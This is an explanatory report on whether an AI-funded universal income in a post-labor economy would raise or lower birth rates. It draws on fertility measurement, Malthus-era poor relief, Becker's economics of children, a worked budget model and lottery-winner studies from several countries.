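# Universal income and birth rates in an economy without work

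## The question, the schemes and how births are measured

A universal income is a regular cash payment to every resident, regardless of need or work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of firms that replace workers with artificial intelligence (AI), lists it among the most discussed responses to automation. If machines come to do most paid work, most people might live on such an income, and the number of people sharing it would then matter a good deal.

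One concern is that a guaranteed income would raise births until there was not enough money for everyone. Parents may have more children if they do not need to earn a living and know that each child will also have an income. A fund that pays out $1 trillion a year gives $10,000 each to 100 million people, but only $8,000 each to 125 million. Thomas Malthus made much the same complaint about English poor relief in 1798.

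The other worry is that population will keep falling whatever governments pay. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) argues that humanity would shrink within a few centuries if the birth rates already normal in much of the world last, and that nobody yet knows of a policy that could do much about it. RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the Chinese government's efforts to raise the birth rate between 2015 and 2025 and judged them unsuccessful.

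The worries conflict less than they seem to, because the outcome depends on a country's starting birth rate as well as the size of the payment's effect. If a payment raised South Korea's births by a tenth, that would be a large effect for a cash transfer, but the country would still have fewer than half the births it needs to keep its population steady. The same increase in a country with a stable population would cause growth that compounds with each generation.

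### The schemes

A post-labor economy is one in which machines do nearly all paid work and wages are a negligible source of income. No such economy has existed yet. An AI-funded income scheme here means a universal income paid from taxes on AI profits or from publicly owned shares in AI and other capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses both sources of funding, including a fund that invests in AI companies and distributes the returns among the population. It also notes that a payment fixed in money would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggests tying the payment to something like total output. The payment per head, which is the money available divided by the number of people entitled to it, would then rise only if output grew faster than population.

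Cash transfers to families can be unconditional or child-linked, and the two kinds affect births differently. An unconditional transfer does not depend on what the recipient does, including having children. A child-linked transfer, such as a baby bonus or a monthly child allowance, is paid when a child is born or while the child is being raised. Unconditional money makes people richer without changing what a child costs, and economists call any resulting change in births an income effect. Child-linked money lowers what parents pay for a child, and any change in births that results from this is a price effect.

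A universal income that includes newborns is partly unconditional and partly conditional on having children. Suppose every resident receives $10,000 a year from birth. A couple gets $20,000 a year whether or not they have children. If they have a baby, the household gets $30,000, and the extra $10,000 a year adds up to $180,000 by the child's eighteenth birthday. The child qualifies for that money unconditionally, but the parents, who control it, get it only by having the baby.

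The mix depends on rules that proposals can leave vague. An adults-only income has no child-linked part, and a half-rate for minors would cut the $180,000 to $90,000. A scheme could also lock the child's share in an account until adulthood. The parents would then have no extra cash for raising the child, though they might feel less need to save for the child. A forecast for a scheme that pays from birth therefore needs evidence on both kinds of transfer, because studies of lottery winners don't cover the $180,000 that comes with having a child.

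### Measuring births

News reports about birth rates usually quote the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if, at every age, she had children at one year's rate for women of that age. *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026), the provisional official count for the United States, gives the number of births in 2025 per 1,000 women in each five-year age group. The rates rise from 0.1 at ages 10 to 14, through 11.7, 52.2 and 85.6, to a peak of 96.2 at ages 30 to 34, then fall through 55.1 and 12.8 to 1.1 for women of 45 and over. They add up to 314.8. A woman spends five years in each group, so multiplying the sum by five gives 1,574 births per 1,000 women, or 1.57 each. The Wall Street Journal got the same figure from the same data, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima.

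The figure of 1.57 combines the birth rates of women of different ages in a single year, so it doesn't describe any actual woman's lifetime. Completed fertility tracks actual women and is the average number of children that a birth cohort, such as women born in the same year, have had by the end of their childbearing years. It can't be known until those years are over. Luo and Zhou (2026), in *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation*, count the childbearing years as ages 15 to 44, so the final number of children for a woman who was 15 when a policy began in 2020 won't be known until 2049. Our World in Data's *Completed cohort fertility rate* (2025) only covers women born up to 1974.

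Replacement level is the fertility at which each generation replaces itself, about 2.1 children per woman in rich countries. Geruso and Spears give a biological explanation for why it is slightly above two. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need 205 births to have 100 daughters, plus one or two more to make up for children who die before they can become parents. Replacement level is higher where more children die. The American Academy of Actuaries' *On Fertility* puts it at up to 2.4 in high-mortality countries and about 2.3 for the world.

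The total fertility rate can also change when women have the same number of children but at different ages. In a hypothetical country, 1,000 women reach each age every year and every woman has two children, one at 28 and one at 32. That makes 2,000 births a year and a rate of 2.0. The government then offers a bonus for births in 2030 and 2031 only, and one in ten of the births due in 2032 and 2033 happens exactly two years early.

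| Year | Births | Total fertility rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| 2030 | 2,200 | 2.2 |
| 2031 | 2,200 | 2.2 |
| 2032 | 1,800 | 1.8 |
| 2033 | 1,800 | 1.8 |
| 2034 | 2,000 | 2.0 |

Every woman still ends up with two children, but a minister who looked at the figures in early 2032 would see a 10% rise and might well call it a success. This is a timing effect, which changes when people have children but not how many they end up with. A family-size effect changes that final number. Demographers call these tempo and quantum effects, respectively.

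A universal income would have no closing date, so the misleading rise in births would last longer. Suppose the same women, now with a permanent income, come to have their children two years younger over the course of a decade. Twelve years' worth of births then fall into ten calendar years. The rate is 2.4 for the whole decade, then returns to 2.0 without dipping below it. Evaluators who stopped after eight years would find births up by a fifth and could easily mistake this for bigger families.

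Real data show the same gap between yearly rates and family size. *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from WPP 2024* (2025), which covers every country, finds that swings in yearly fertility often had little effect, and never a sudden effect, on the number of children a cohort ended up with. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, make the same point about policies to encourage births, which can change yearly rates a lot without substantially changing how many children women have over their lives.

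### Where births stand now

The world figure comes from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the latest edition on the UN Population Division's website in October 2026. South Korea's figure for 2025 comes from KIHASA, a state research institute. Its latest quarterly figure comes from the national statistics ministry, as reported in The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). China does not regularly publish a fertility rate. Its last official one was 1.3 for 2020, according to the news site The Journal, so the entry below is a demographer's estimate from Caixin Global's *China's population decline accelerates as births hit modern era low in 2025* (2026). Rwanda is included as a country with higher fertility, using its National Institute of Statistics' results from a 2025 national survey.

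| Place | Total fertility rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2.25 | UN estimate, 2024 edition |
| United States | 1.57 | 2025, provisional |
| South Korea | 0.80 | 2025 |
| South Korea | 0.9 | July to September 2026 |
| China | about 0.96 | 2025, unofficial estimate |
| Rwanda | 3.7 | 2025 survey |

The world fertility rate may already be too low to sustain the population. It is just under 2.3 births per woman, which the American Academy of Actuaries gives as the global replacement threshold. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity is probably below replacement as of 2026. Total population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement, because so many women are still young.

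China's rate is an estimate, but it is almost certainly falling, because the official count of births dropped 17%, from 9.54 million in 2024 to 7.92 million in 2025. Rwanda's rate was 6.1 as recently as 2005. A few countries are still near that level, including Chad, at 6.0 according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*.

Births in South Korea have rebounded unexpectedly. In the first nine months of 2026 they were 14.3% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981. Some of the increase is because more Koreans are now in their thirties, which adds births without necessarily raising the fertility rate. Some may also be births that couples had delayed. KIHASA cites research which found that the 2024 rise may partly have come from couples catching up on marriages and births they had put off during the pandemic. It is too early to know how much of the rebound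 will lead to larger families, because the women concerned are still having children.

### Why richer people's smaller families settle little

Rich countries have fewer births per woman than poor ones, and within many countries richer families have long been smaller. Neither pattern shows that money lowers births, or that a generous universal income would lower them further.

Today's link between high earnings and small families is a poor guide to how a universal income would affect births, especially in a post-labor economy. People with high incomes have usually spent longer in education, which raises pay and also delays the first child. Family size also affects income to some extent, because a mother who leaves her job to raise three children earns less. High earners mostly get their money by working, so they could have spent the time they give a child earning more. A universal income doesn't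 depend on having a job, and in a post-labor economy hardly anyone would be giving up wages to raise a child.

The link is not fixed either. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that most of the recent fall in fertility has come from countries outside the rich world, and from women with less money and schooling.

People can make the same mistake about whole countries. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* describes Singapore as the place "where money did not help". Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, and the government has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year. The article calls Singapore a "control group", but there is no Singapore without incentives to compare it with. Without them, the rate might have fallen to 0.87 anyway, or to 0.7. Someone could make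 the opposite mistake about South Korea by crediting its rebound to government support for newlyweds merely because the two happened together.

An estimate is causal when it compares what happened with a credible stand-in for what would have happened otherwise. Luo and Zhou define a policy's effect this way, as the fertility of women at a given age minus the fertility the same women would have had without the policy. The second quantity, called the counterfactual, is never observed, so researchers have to find other people whose fertility can stand in for it.

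The best comparisons come from random assignment. If a lottery or randomised trial decides who gets the money, recipients and non-recipients differ at the outset only by luck, and with enough people those differences average out. When a government pays everyone in a region at once, researchers commonly use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in that region with the change in a similar region that has no payment. If the total fertility rate falls from 1.80 to 1.75 in the region with the payment and from 1.80 to 1.60 in the other, the payment appears to have added 0.15 births per woman, even though the rate fell in both. This estimate assumes that the two regions would have followed parallel trends without the payment. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the payment began, but not whether they would have stayed parallel.

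Even a flawless comparison of this kind measures what extra cash does in an economy where most households, including a lottery winner's neighbours, still live on wages. Under an AI-funded income scheme, everyone would get the money at once and almost nobody would earn a wage. No control group has ever lived under those conditions.

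## What economic theory predicts when wages disappear

### Malthus and English poor relief

Malthus based his objection to poor relief on a wider argument that population can grow much faster than the food supply and that this keeps most people poor. Under England's Old Poor Law, which lasted until 1834, each parish taxed its property holders to support its poor, and from the 1790s many parishes paid farm labourers an allowance for each child beyond the second or third. Malthus believed that couples normally limited births by delaying marriage until they could afford a family, which he called the preventive check. He thought relief weakened this check because couples who knew the parish would feed their children had less reason to wait.

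Malthus later softened this position. *Was Malthus right?* (Davenport, 2025) describes how census results and reports from other societies persuaded him that some European populations could limit their growth without famine or disease. He also acknowledged that the poor laws had helped prevent famine in England. In 1807 he conceded that relief had raised births less than one might expect, which he attributed to a shortage of cottages for young couples.

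Historians still disagree about whether poor relief raised births. The best evidence that it did comes from *Malthus Was Right After All* (Boyer 1989), which compared 214 parishes in south-eastern England using births from 1826 to 1830. The usual allowance was 1.5 shillings a week per eligible child, which added about 14% to a labourer's yearly income. Parishes that started paying at the third child had birth rates 25% higher than parishes with no allowance, after adjusting for wages, housing, infant deaths and several other differences. Where payments started at the fourth child, birth rates were 17% higher. Boyer estimated that allowances raised the national birth rate by 14.2% in 1824 and by 8.7% in 1832, when fewer parishes were paying them.

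The true effects may be smaller. Birth rates were also 17% higher in parishes that started paying allowances at the fifth child, although by Boyer's calculation the allowance there was worth much less to a typical family, and sometimes nothing. The 1831 census did not record ages, so Boyer measured births per 100 families, which would have made a parish with many young wives look unusually fertile. High birth rates might also have led parishes to adopt allowances, though Boyer tested for this and found no sign of it.

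Earlier work by the historian James Huzel suggested the opposite. He followed 22 parishes that abolished allowances and found that births and marriages rose afterwards in most of them. Boyer replied that these parishes may have abolished them because wages were going up, which would also have encouraged marriage.

Malthus expected relief to raise births through marriage. Wrigley and Smith (2019), in *Malthus and the Poor Law*, used the 1851 census to compare marriage patterns in farming counties where this kind of relief was common with patterns elsewhere, and concluded that he was mistaken. Their finding also poses a problem for Boyer's argument. If relief raised births without bringing marriages forward, it must have raised births within marriage, but the population historians whom Boyer cites found no significant swings in births within marriage between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries.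 However, the census was taken 17 years after the old system ended, so only the older couples in it had married under that system.

Even if Boyer is right, his main result concerns a child-linked transfer. He separately measured something closer to an income effect, and found birth rates about 4.4% higher where labourers earned 10% more. The child-linked part of a universal income could have a much stronger effect than the English allowances. With the $10,000 payments described earlier, a couple's first child would raise their income by half, whereas the allowance raised a labourer's income by 14%, usually not until his third or fourth child.

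### Children cost money and time

Modern economic thinking about family size starts with Becker's *An Economic Analysis of Fertility* (1960). Becker treated children as something like a durable good, which parents pay for over many years and get satisfaction from in return. Like Malthus, he expected richer parents to want more children, but he thought the effect would be small because contraception had made it much easier to limit births and child mortality was already too low for extra income to reduce it much.

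Becker also pointed out that parents decide how many children to have and how much to spend on each, for example on a separate bedroom, a private college or dance lessons. He called this spending the "quality" of children, and stressed that he meant nothing moral by it. He compared children to cars. Estimates he cited suggested that when incomes rose by 10%, families spent about 20% more on cars but owned only about 3% more of them. Most of the extra money went on better cars, and he expected the same pattern with children.

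A child takes time as well as money. Economists value that time at what the parents could have earned by working, and call this its opportunity cost. A household that could earn $60,000 a year and gives up 15% of its working time for a child loses $9,000 a year. Jones, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2010), in *Fertility Theories*, reviewed the main explanations of why richer people have fewer children and found that almost all assume that raising children takes the parents' own time.

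### A worked example

A small model shows how much difference it could make if parents no longer gave up wages to raise a child. A household can earn a wage *w* if it spends no time on children, and it has other income *y*. Each child costs *p* in goods and takes up a share *t* of earning time, and the government may pay the parents *b* per child. With *n* children, the parents earn *w*(1 − *tn*). If *c* is what they spend on themselves, their budget is:

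c + pn = w(1 − tn) + y + bn

Moving everything that depends on the number of children to the left gives:

c + (p + tw − b)n = w + y

The right-hand side is the household's full income, meaning what it would have if nobody gave up any work for children. The bracket is the full cost of one child. If parents always devote the same share *a* of full income to children, then:

n = a(w + y) / (p + tw − b)

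Suppose the household could earn $60,000 a year, and each child costs $12,000 a year in goods plus 15% of earning time. The full cost of a child is then $21,000 a year. If *a*, the share of potential earnings that goes to children, is 0.56, the household has 1.6 children, close to the current American rate. The share looks high because it includes lost pay. Of the $33,600 a year that goes to children, the parents spend $19,200 on goods and give up $14,400 in earnings.

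Now replace the wage with a universal income.

| Household's income | Full income | Full cost of a child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of $60,000 | $60,000 | $21,000 | 1.6 |
| Universal income of $60,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 | 2.8 |
| Universal income of $60,000, plus $6,000 per child | $60,000 | $6,000 | 5.6 |
| Universal income of $30,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | 1.4 |

The model predicts a baby boom when the universal income fully replaces the wage. Full income is $60,000 in each of the first three rows, so none of the increase is an income effect. Births rise from 1.6 to 2.8 because parents no longer give up pay to raise a child, and they double when the government also covers half of the remaining cost. Lottery studies cannot measure the first effect because winners can still work for pay.

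A smaller universal income could have the opposite effect. At $30,000, the household has lost half its full income, which outweighs the lower cost of a child, and the number of children falls to 1.4. The break-even point is about $34,300, or 57% of the old wage. Reaching 2.1 children, roughly replacement level, would take $45,000.

The formula also gives no sensible answer if the payment for a child exceeds the cost of raising one. If the $60,000 were made up of two adult shares and every child brought another $30,000, parents would gain $18,000 a year on each child, and something outside the model would have to limit family size.

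### Which assumptions carry the result

These results depend mostly on the constant share. In the first three rows of the table, parents spend exactly $26,400 a year on themselves, so all the savings from cheaper children go into having more children rather than into holidays or a bigger house.

A constant share also means that 10% more full income leads to 10% more children, a much larger effect than lottery studies suggest. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility* (Bulman, Goodman and Isen, 2025) found that winnings in the United States mostly changed the timing of births. *Fortunate Families?*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, found a positive but fairly small income effect in Sweden. Parents may also respond weakly to the cost of a child. If a 10% fall in that cost raised births by only about 2%, the same universal income would raise the number of children from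 1.6 to 1.8, and the extra $6,000 per child would bring it to 2.1.

A more basic problem is that the model gets today's pattern backwards. It predicts 2.2 children for a household that could earn $120,000, more than for a lower-earning household, but higher earners in the United States have long had fewer children than lower earners. Jones and colleagues show that a model of this form can't produce the real pattern without further assumptions. One remedy is to assume that parents readily switch between children and other spending, so that a higher wage discourages having children more than the extra income encourages it. That would make the predicted boom larger, since such parents would also readily switch to having more children once children became cheaper.

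Another way to make the model match the data is to give parents some income that doesn't come from work and assume that raising children takes time but no money. Births then fall as wages rise. Jones and colleagues doubted that this could be the main explanation, because few families get much from gifts, inheritances or lotteries. In a post-labor economy, almost all income would come from sources other than work, and this version of the model predicts that the number of children grows without limit as the wage approaches zero. It is useful for comparing people with different wages, but not for forecasting births when there are no wages.

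Jones and colleagues also developed an explanation in which people who want large families put less into their education and careers, and earn less as a result. A high earner with one child might have stopped there because she never wanted more, and losing her salary wouldn't change that. This explanation fits the present pattern without assuming that parents switch so readily between children and other spending. If it is right, comparisons between high and low earners exaggerate how many births the end of wages would add.

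### Spending more on each child

Parents might spend more on each child, using the money they no longer lose in wages. In the worked example, a family with 1.6 children has $45,600 in cash while it depends on wages and $60,000 after the switch. If it spent the whole difference on those children, spending per child would rise from $12,000 to $21,000. The full cost of a child and the number of children would then both return to their original levels.

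Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, explained why this kind of spending can hold down family size. Spending an extra $3,000 a year on each child costs a family with two children $6,000 and a family with four $12,000, so raising spending per child is more expensive for larger families. Higher spending per child also makes another child more expensive. If parents expect to spend $15,000 on every child instead of $12,000, a further child costs them $15,000. More income can therefore reduce the number of children if parents use it to pay for much more education and training, as Heckman (2021) notes in lecture slides on this work. Jones and colleagues add that letting parents choose how much to spend per child is not enough by itself to make richer families smaller. The result also depends on further assumptions about what parents want.

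This force would probably weaken if education no longer earned a wage. Parents who pay for tutors and college partly to help their child get a good job would lose that reason, and the child would have a universal income anyway. If families in the example cut $4,000 of such spending per child, the cost of a child would fall to $8,000 and the predicted number of children would rise from 2.8 to 4.2. But in Becker's account, parents spend more on a child because it gives them satisfaction, which doesn't depend on the child's future earnings. Parents in a society without jobs could still spend a lot on music lessons, travel and a larger home.

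### Competition over status

Some spending on children is meant to keep up with other families. Becker rejected a common argument that social pressure makes children more expensive for the rich. He thought this pressure changed what parents chose to buy, as it might with cars, and saw no reason for it to make richer families smaller.

*Land reforms and population growth* (Lehmijoki and Palokangas, 2016) uses a model of family size in which a family's status depends on its wealth per head compared with other families. An extra child lowers the family's status because its wealth is divided among more people. A universal income that included children would reduce this loss, since each child would bring a payment, but it would not remove it, because a house or a family fortune would still have to be divided.

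When families compete for scarce places, extra income may only raise the price. If every family has another $10,000 and wants a place at the same few schools, those schools can charge more and admit the same number of children. The cost of a child then rises along with the universal income, and births may not rise at all.

If there were no jobs to compete for, part of this contest would lose its purpose, and parents might be content with an ordinary school. But they might also keep competing, since a degree from a famous university could keep its prestige after it stopped leading to a salary. They could also put more money into sport, music or getting their children into the right social circles. It is hard to know which would happen, because parents who pay for schooling today are buying both job prospects and status.

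### What else parents could do with their time

Time still has value when it can't earn a wage, because people also want time for themselves. The worked example wrongly assumes it has none. The parents in the example give up 24% of their former working time with 1.6 children, 42% with 2.8 and 84% with 5.6, and some couples would rather use that time to travel, see friends or sleep.

If the free time lost to a child were worth as much to parents as the $9,000 of lost pay had been, the full cost of a child would stay at $21,000 and there would be no boom. For most people, that time is probably worth less. Someone who no longer had a full-time job would have perhaps 40 more free hours a week and would miss each one less. Parents also enjoy some of the time they spend with their children, so not all of it is a loss.

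Birth rates also depend on how good the alternatives to having children are. Becker wrote that children have no good substitutes, though perhaps "many poor ones". A post-labor economy might offer much better entertainment and companionship than people have now, so spending an evening at home with a toddler would mean giving up more.

Without paid careers, some young adults would start families earlier. Many now spend their twenties studying and getting established at work. If education no longer led to a wage, those who study to get a job would have those years free, at an age when having children is biologically easier. This might change only when people have children, though an earlier start also leaves more time for another child.

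### Support in old age

In many societies, parents have relied on their children for income when they could no longer work. When Becker counted the cost of a child, he subtracted any money and help the parents expected in return. A secure universal income would remove much of the need for this support, and children without wages would have less to give. A child would become a worse investment, which should reduce births.

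In rich countries the effect would probably be small, because pensions already provide most old-age support. It would cancel the boom in the worked example only if parents lost an expected return worth $9,000 a year for each child. Becker thought that even in the nineteenth-century United States, most families probably spent more on raising a child than they later got back.

Parents may also care about their children's future for its own sake. Becker and Barro modelled this in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, assuming that each generation values its children's wellbeing. In their model, people have another child when its value to the family is at least the net cost of raising it. *Do Baby Bonuses Increase Fertility?* (Hartley and Jaros, 2026) uses a version of this model in which a payment at birth lowers that cost and so raises births.

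Becker and Barro's model also predicts that births fall when social security grows faster. An AI-funded income scheme might not have the same effect. Ordinary social security taxes workers to pay the old, so parents who care about their children's finances can expect each child to be taxed. Under an AI-funded scheme, the children would pay no tax on wages and would receive an income for life, which would make having another child more attractive to such parents. The effect of an AI boom is also hard to predict, because it could bring both faster technical progress, which lowers births in the model, and higher interest rates, which raise them.

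The loss of old-age support as a reason to have children would matter most in countries where parents still depend on their children. Some of these countries also have high birth rates, so a universal income could reduce births there even if it raised them in the United States. But parents would have to trust the payments to last for the rest of their lives, and they might not trust a government that had only just started making them.

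## Lottery winners

A lottery win is about as close as real life comes to a pure income effect. The winner has more money, but the wage they can earn and the cost of childcare or an extra bedroom stay the same. Because winners are picked at random, they can be fairly compared with similar players who lost.

Other changes in wealth or income have several effects at once. When house prices rise, owners get richer, but a bigger home for a growing family also costs more. People who lose their jobs have less income, but they also have more free time and more reason to worry about the future. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility* (Tsai, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which women's job losses reduced births more than men's did, even though a man's job loss cost the family more money. An income effect alone would have produced the opposite pattern.

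### Comparing winners fairly

People who buy more tickets win more often, and they may differ from other people in ways that affect family size. Cesarini and colleagues could account for this because they knew the rules of each lottery and, where it mattered, how many tickets people held. They followed about 77,000 Swedes aged 18 to 44 and compared them only within groups where prize size was random. In a monthly subscription lottery, they matched each big winner with up to 100 losing players of similar age and sex who held the same number of tickets. In a scratch-card lottery, they compared people who had all won the chance to draw a lump sum of 50,000 to 5 million kronor on live television. The third group had savings accounts that entered them in prize draws.

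Bulman and colleagues used the American tax records of 888,000 people aged 25 to 44 who won at least $1,000 in state lotteries between 2000 and 2019, and counted births from applications for children's Social Security cards. The tax records don't show how many tickets people bought, so the researchers combined three comparisons: before and after the win, large prizes and small ones, and current winners and people who won six years later.

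Comparing future winners of large and small prizes shows whether people who win large prizes would have had more children anyway. Suppose that over five years winners of large prizes have 0.29 children each and winners of small prizes have 0.25. The gap of 0.04 could come from the money or from other differences between the two groups. If future winners of large prizes already have 0.03 more children each than future winners of small prizes at the same ages, the money explains only the remaining 0.01.

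Tsai and colleagues used the same approach for 406,922 Taiwanese winners aged 20 to 44. Taiwanese shop receipts carry lottery numbers, so people can enter without buying a ticket. This may be why the winners closely resembled the general population. Their average income before the win was NT$308,000 a year, the same as the average for everyone in that age group.

### How many more children

In Sweden, a prize of one million kronor led to an average of 0.033 more children per winner over the next ten years, or about one extra child for every 30 winners. A million kronor was about $140,000, more than five years of a typical adult's disposable income. Winners of very small prizes had an average of 0.39 children in that time, so the increase was about 8%. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.066 more children per winner.

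In the Swedish study, only the men clearly had more children. Men had 0.056 more per million kronor won, while women had 0.008 more, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But the difference between men and women could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that winning has no effect on how many children women have.

Tsai and colleagues found a larger effect in Taiwan. A prize of NT$5 million, about $165,000, led winners to have an average of 0.063 more children within six years, 20% more than they would otherwise have had in that time. Their total number of children rose by only about 5%, because the average winner already had 0.88 children.

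The estimated wealth elasticity of fertility is 0.15, meaning that 10% more wealth leads to about 1.5% more births. This figure applies to wealth, not income. The average winner's household had assets of about NT$3.8 million and an income of NT$524,000 a year. A 10% rise in wealth is therefore a single payment of about NT$380,000, while a 10% rise in income adds about NT$52,400 every year and exceeds that payment after a little over seven years.

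In the United States, Bulman and colleagues found essentially no increase in the number of children winners had. After five years, they estimated an effect of 0.0007 children per $100,000 won, and they could rule out an effect above 0.01, or one extra child for every 100 people who won $100,000.

Cesarini and colleagues put all three results on the same scale. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their figures.

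| Country | Extra children per $100,000 after five years | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.021 | 0.003 to 0.039 |
| Taiwan | 0.014 | 0.006 to 0.021 |
| United States | 0.001 | −0.009 to 0.010 |
| All three pooled | 0.0095 | 0.004 to 0.015 |

The pooled estimate is about one extra child for every 105 people who win $100,000. More precise studies have more weight, so Taiwan accounts for about half of the estimate, the United States for 38% and Sweden for 10%.

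Cesarini and colleagues took the other two countries' figures from 2022 versions of those studies. The American estimate is the same in the 2025 version, but Tsai and colleagues now put the Taiwanese effect at 0.020 per $100,000 after adjusting for local prices, so an updated average would probably be a little higher. The average may also not describe any of the three countries well, because if the true effect were the same everywhere, chance would produce estimates this far apart only about 4% of the time.

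### Earlier births or bigger families

American winners mostly had children sooner. For every $100,000 won, births rose by 0.44 per 100 winners in the year after the win. By the fourth year, births were an estimated 0.45 per 100 lower, which cancelled the gain, although that drop isn't statistically significant on its own. The early rise came almost entirely from childless winners, whose births rose by a fifth, or 0.9 per 100 winners from a base of about 4.5.

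The Swedish and Taiwanese results look more like effects on family size. Swedish winners had 0.012 more children per million kronor won after two years, 0.029 after five and 0.033 after ten, with no sign of a later drop. The average winner was 34 at the draw, so after ten years many of the women were near the end of their childbearing years.

Taiwanese winners who were 30 or older at the draw were 43 on average by the end of the study, and they still had 0.05 more children for every NT$5 million won. Winners in their twenties had 0.1 more, but the people they were compared with had many years left to catch up.

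### Who responds

The Taiwanese prizes mostly led to first births. Childless winners had 0.102 more children per NT$5 million won, while winners who were already parents had 0.032 more. Married couples without children had the largest increase, at 0.178.

Parents spent some of the money on the children they already had, as Becker's theory predicts. A prize of NT$5 million made them almost 6 percentage points more likely to buy a home in a neighbourhood where more young people went to top universities. It also raised the share of their children who studied abroad from 1.4% to 2.7%. Tsai and colleagues found no clear effect on whether the children went to university.

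A shortage of cash seems to have kept some people from having children. Taiwanese lottery winners with no bank deposits had 0.085 more children, while those with savings had 0.019 more, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. A universal income might therefore have the most effect on people with no savings and no children yet.

### Why the countries differ

Swedish winners had more extra children than American winners, even though Swedish parents already get more help with the cost of raising children. They share 480 days of paid leave and get a monthly allowance for each child, while American parents get no federal paid leave and often face large medical bills. If cost were the main obstacle to having children, the United States should have had the largest response. Tsai and colleagues concluded that child costs probably don't explain the difference.

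Marriage may explain part of the increase in births. In Sweden, winning a million kronor raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, an increase of nearly a third. Changes in marriage and divorce could account for about 20 to 40% of the extra children that male winners had. In Taiwan, the prizes also led more single men to marry, but had no clear effect on single women. Tsai and colleagues attribute 29% of the overall effect on births to marriage.

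These shares are uncertain, because some couples marry after deciding to have a child. Cesarini and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes the money didn't change how many children the men wanted. If it did, some of the men married because they wanted children, and the calculation overstates the share due to marriage.

American winners also married more, but had no more children in the end. For every $100,000 won, single winners were 2.7 percentage points more likely to be married a year later, with similar effects for men and women. By the fifth year the effect had fallen to 1.2 points, partly because some of the new marriages had ended and partly because other people had married by then. More than half of the earlier first births among single winners coincided with a marriage, so the money seems to have made both happen sooner. Tsai and colleagues suggest that marriage and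 childbearing are less closely linked in the United States, which fits the results but doesn't explain why the link is weaker.

Poorer Americans may be more likely to play the lottery, which could make the American winners unusual. Bulman and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the general population and still found no lasting increase in births. They also tried prize limits similar to those in the Swedish study, but American men and women still didn't respond differently. They think the remaining differences probably come from the two countries' laws and social norms, but no one has identified which ones matter.

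### Very large prizes

Among the 888,000 American winners, only those with the largest prizes showed any sign of having more children. The 815 people who won $1 million or more, with a median prize of $2.4 million, had about 0.07 more children each after five years than people who had won less than $10,000. This difference is only marginally significant, and Bulman and colleagues tested six prize ranges, so it could easily be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, it is small for a prize many times the cost of raising a child.

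Taiwanese jackpot winners responded more strongly. Those who won over NT$50 million, roughly $1.65 million, had 0.275 more children on average, and winners of NT$5 million to NT$50 million had 0.10 more. The effect grew with the prize, but each extra dollar added less, so scaling up the effect of an ordinary prize in proportion to the prize would predict too many births among jackpot winners.

### Georgia's land lottery of 1832

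The longest follow-up comes from a lottery held almost two centuries ago. Georgia was evicting the Cherokee from the north-west of the state and gave away their land by drawing names from a drum. Nearly every white man in the state was eligible, and *Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2015) estimates that 98% of those eligible entered, so the results aren't specific to keen gamblers. The average prize was worth about five years of an unskilled worker's pay, and winners could sell their claim without seeing the land.

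Winners had 0.18 more children than losers over the following 18 years. Relative to incomes, the prize was about as large as a million kronor in modern Sweden, but the effect was more than five times as big. Part of the difference may come from the longer follow-up. Children could also work on a farm, and a father with more land had more use for them. For winners who kept their land or bought more elsewhere, the prize may have made children more valuable as well as the family richer.

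Bleakley and Ferrie found that winners' sons had fewer children each, which roughly offset the extra births and left winners and losers with similar numbers of grandchildren. A one-time gain in births may therefore not carry through to later generations, although a universal income, unlike a plot of land won in 1832, would also go to the grandchildren.

### From a prize to a monthly income

A universal income would arrive in instalments, so applying the lottery results to it means finding the lump sum that could pay for those instalments. If the money earns interest at a rate *r* until it is paid out, a yearly payment *P* for *n* years is worth:

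lump sum = P × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

An income of $1,000 a month is worth a lump sum of about $196,000 today, on the terms that Cesarini and colleagues use (20 years at 2% interest). The payments total $240,000, and interest on the lump sum covers the difference. At the pooled rate of 0.0095 more children per $100,000, the income would lead to roughly 0.02 more children per recipient.

Both partners in a couple would get a universal income, which doubles the household's gain and brings the predicted effect to about 0.04 children per couple. The American total fertility rate of 1.57 is about 0.53 below replacement level, so the increase would close around 7% of the gap. In South Korea, where the rate was 0.80 in 2025, it would close about 3%.

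Other reasonable assumptions give higher or lower answers. The same couple would have 0.08 more children at the Swedish rate, or about 16% of the American gap, but almost no additional children at the American rate. A 32-year-old who expected the income until age 80 would value it at about $368,000, and two such people would have 0.07 more children at the pooled rate. The estimates cover only five years of births, mostly among people in their thirties, and someone who received the income from age 18 would have longer to respond.

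Tsai and colleagues equate their NT$5 million prize with a universal income of about $400 a month. They spread the money over 80 years at 2.5% interest, although the average winner was already 32. Over the 48 years until that winner turned 80, the prize would pay about $500 a month. That would raise the average winner's income, which was about $850 a month, by nearly 60%. An effect of 0.06 children looks strong for $500 a month, possibly because the size of a payment relative to people's existing income matters more than its value in dollars.

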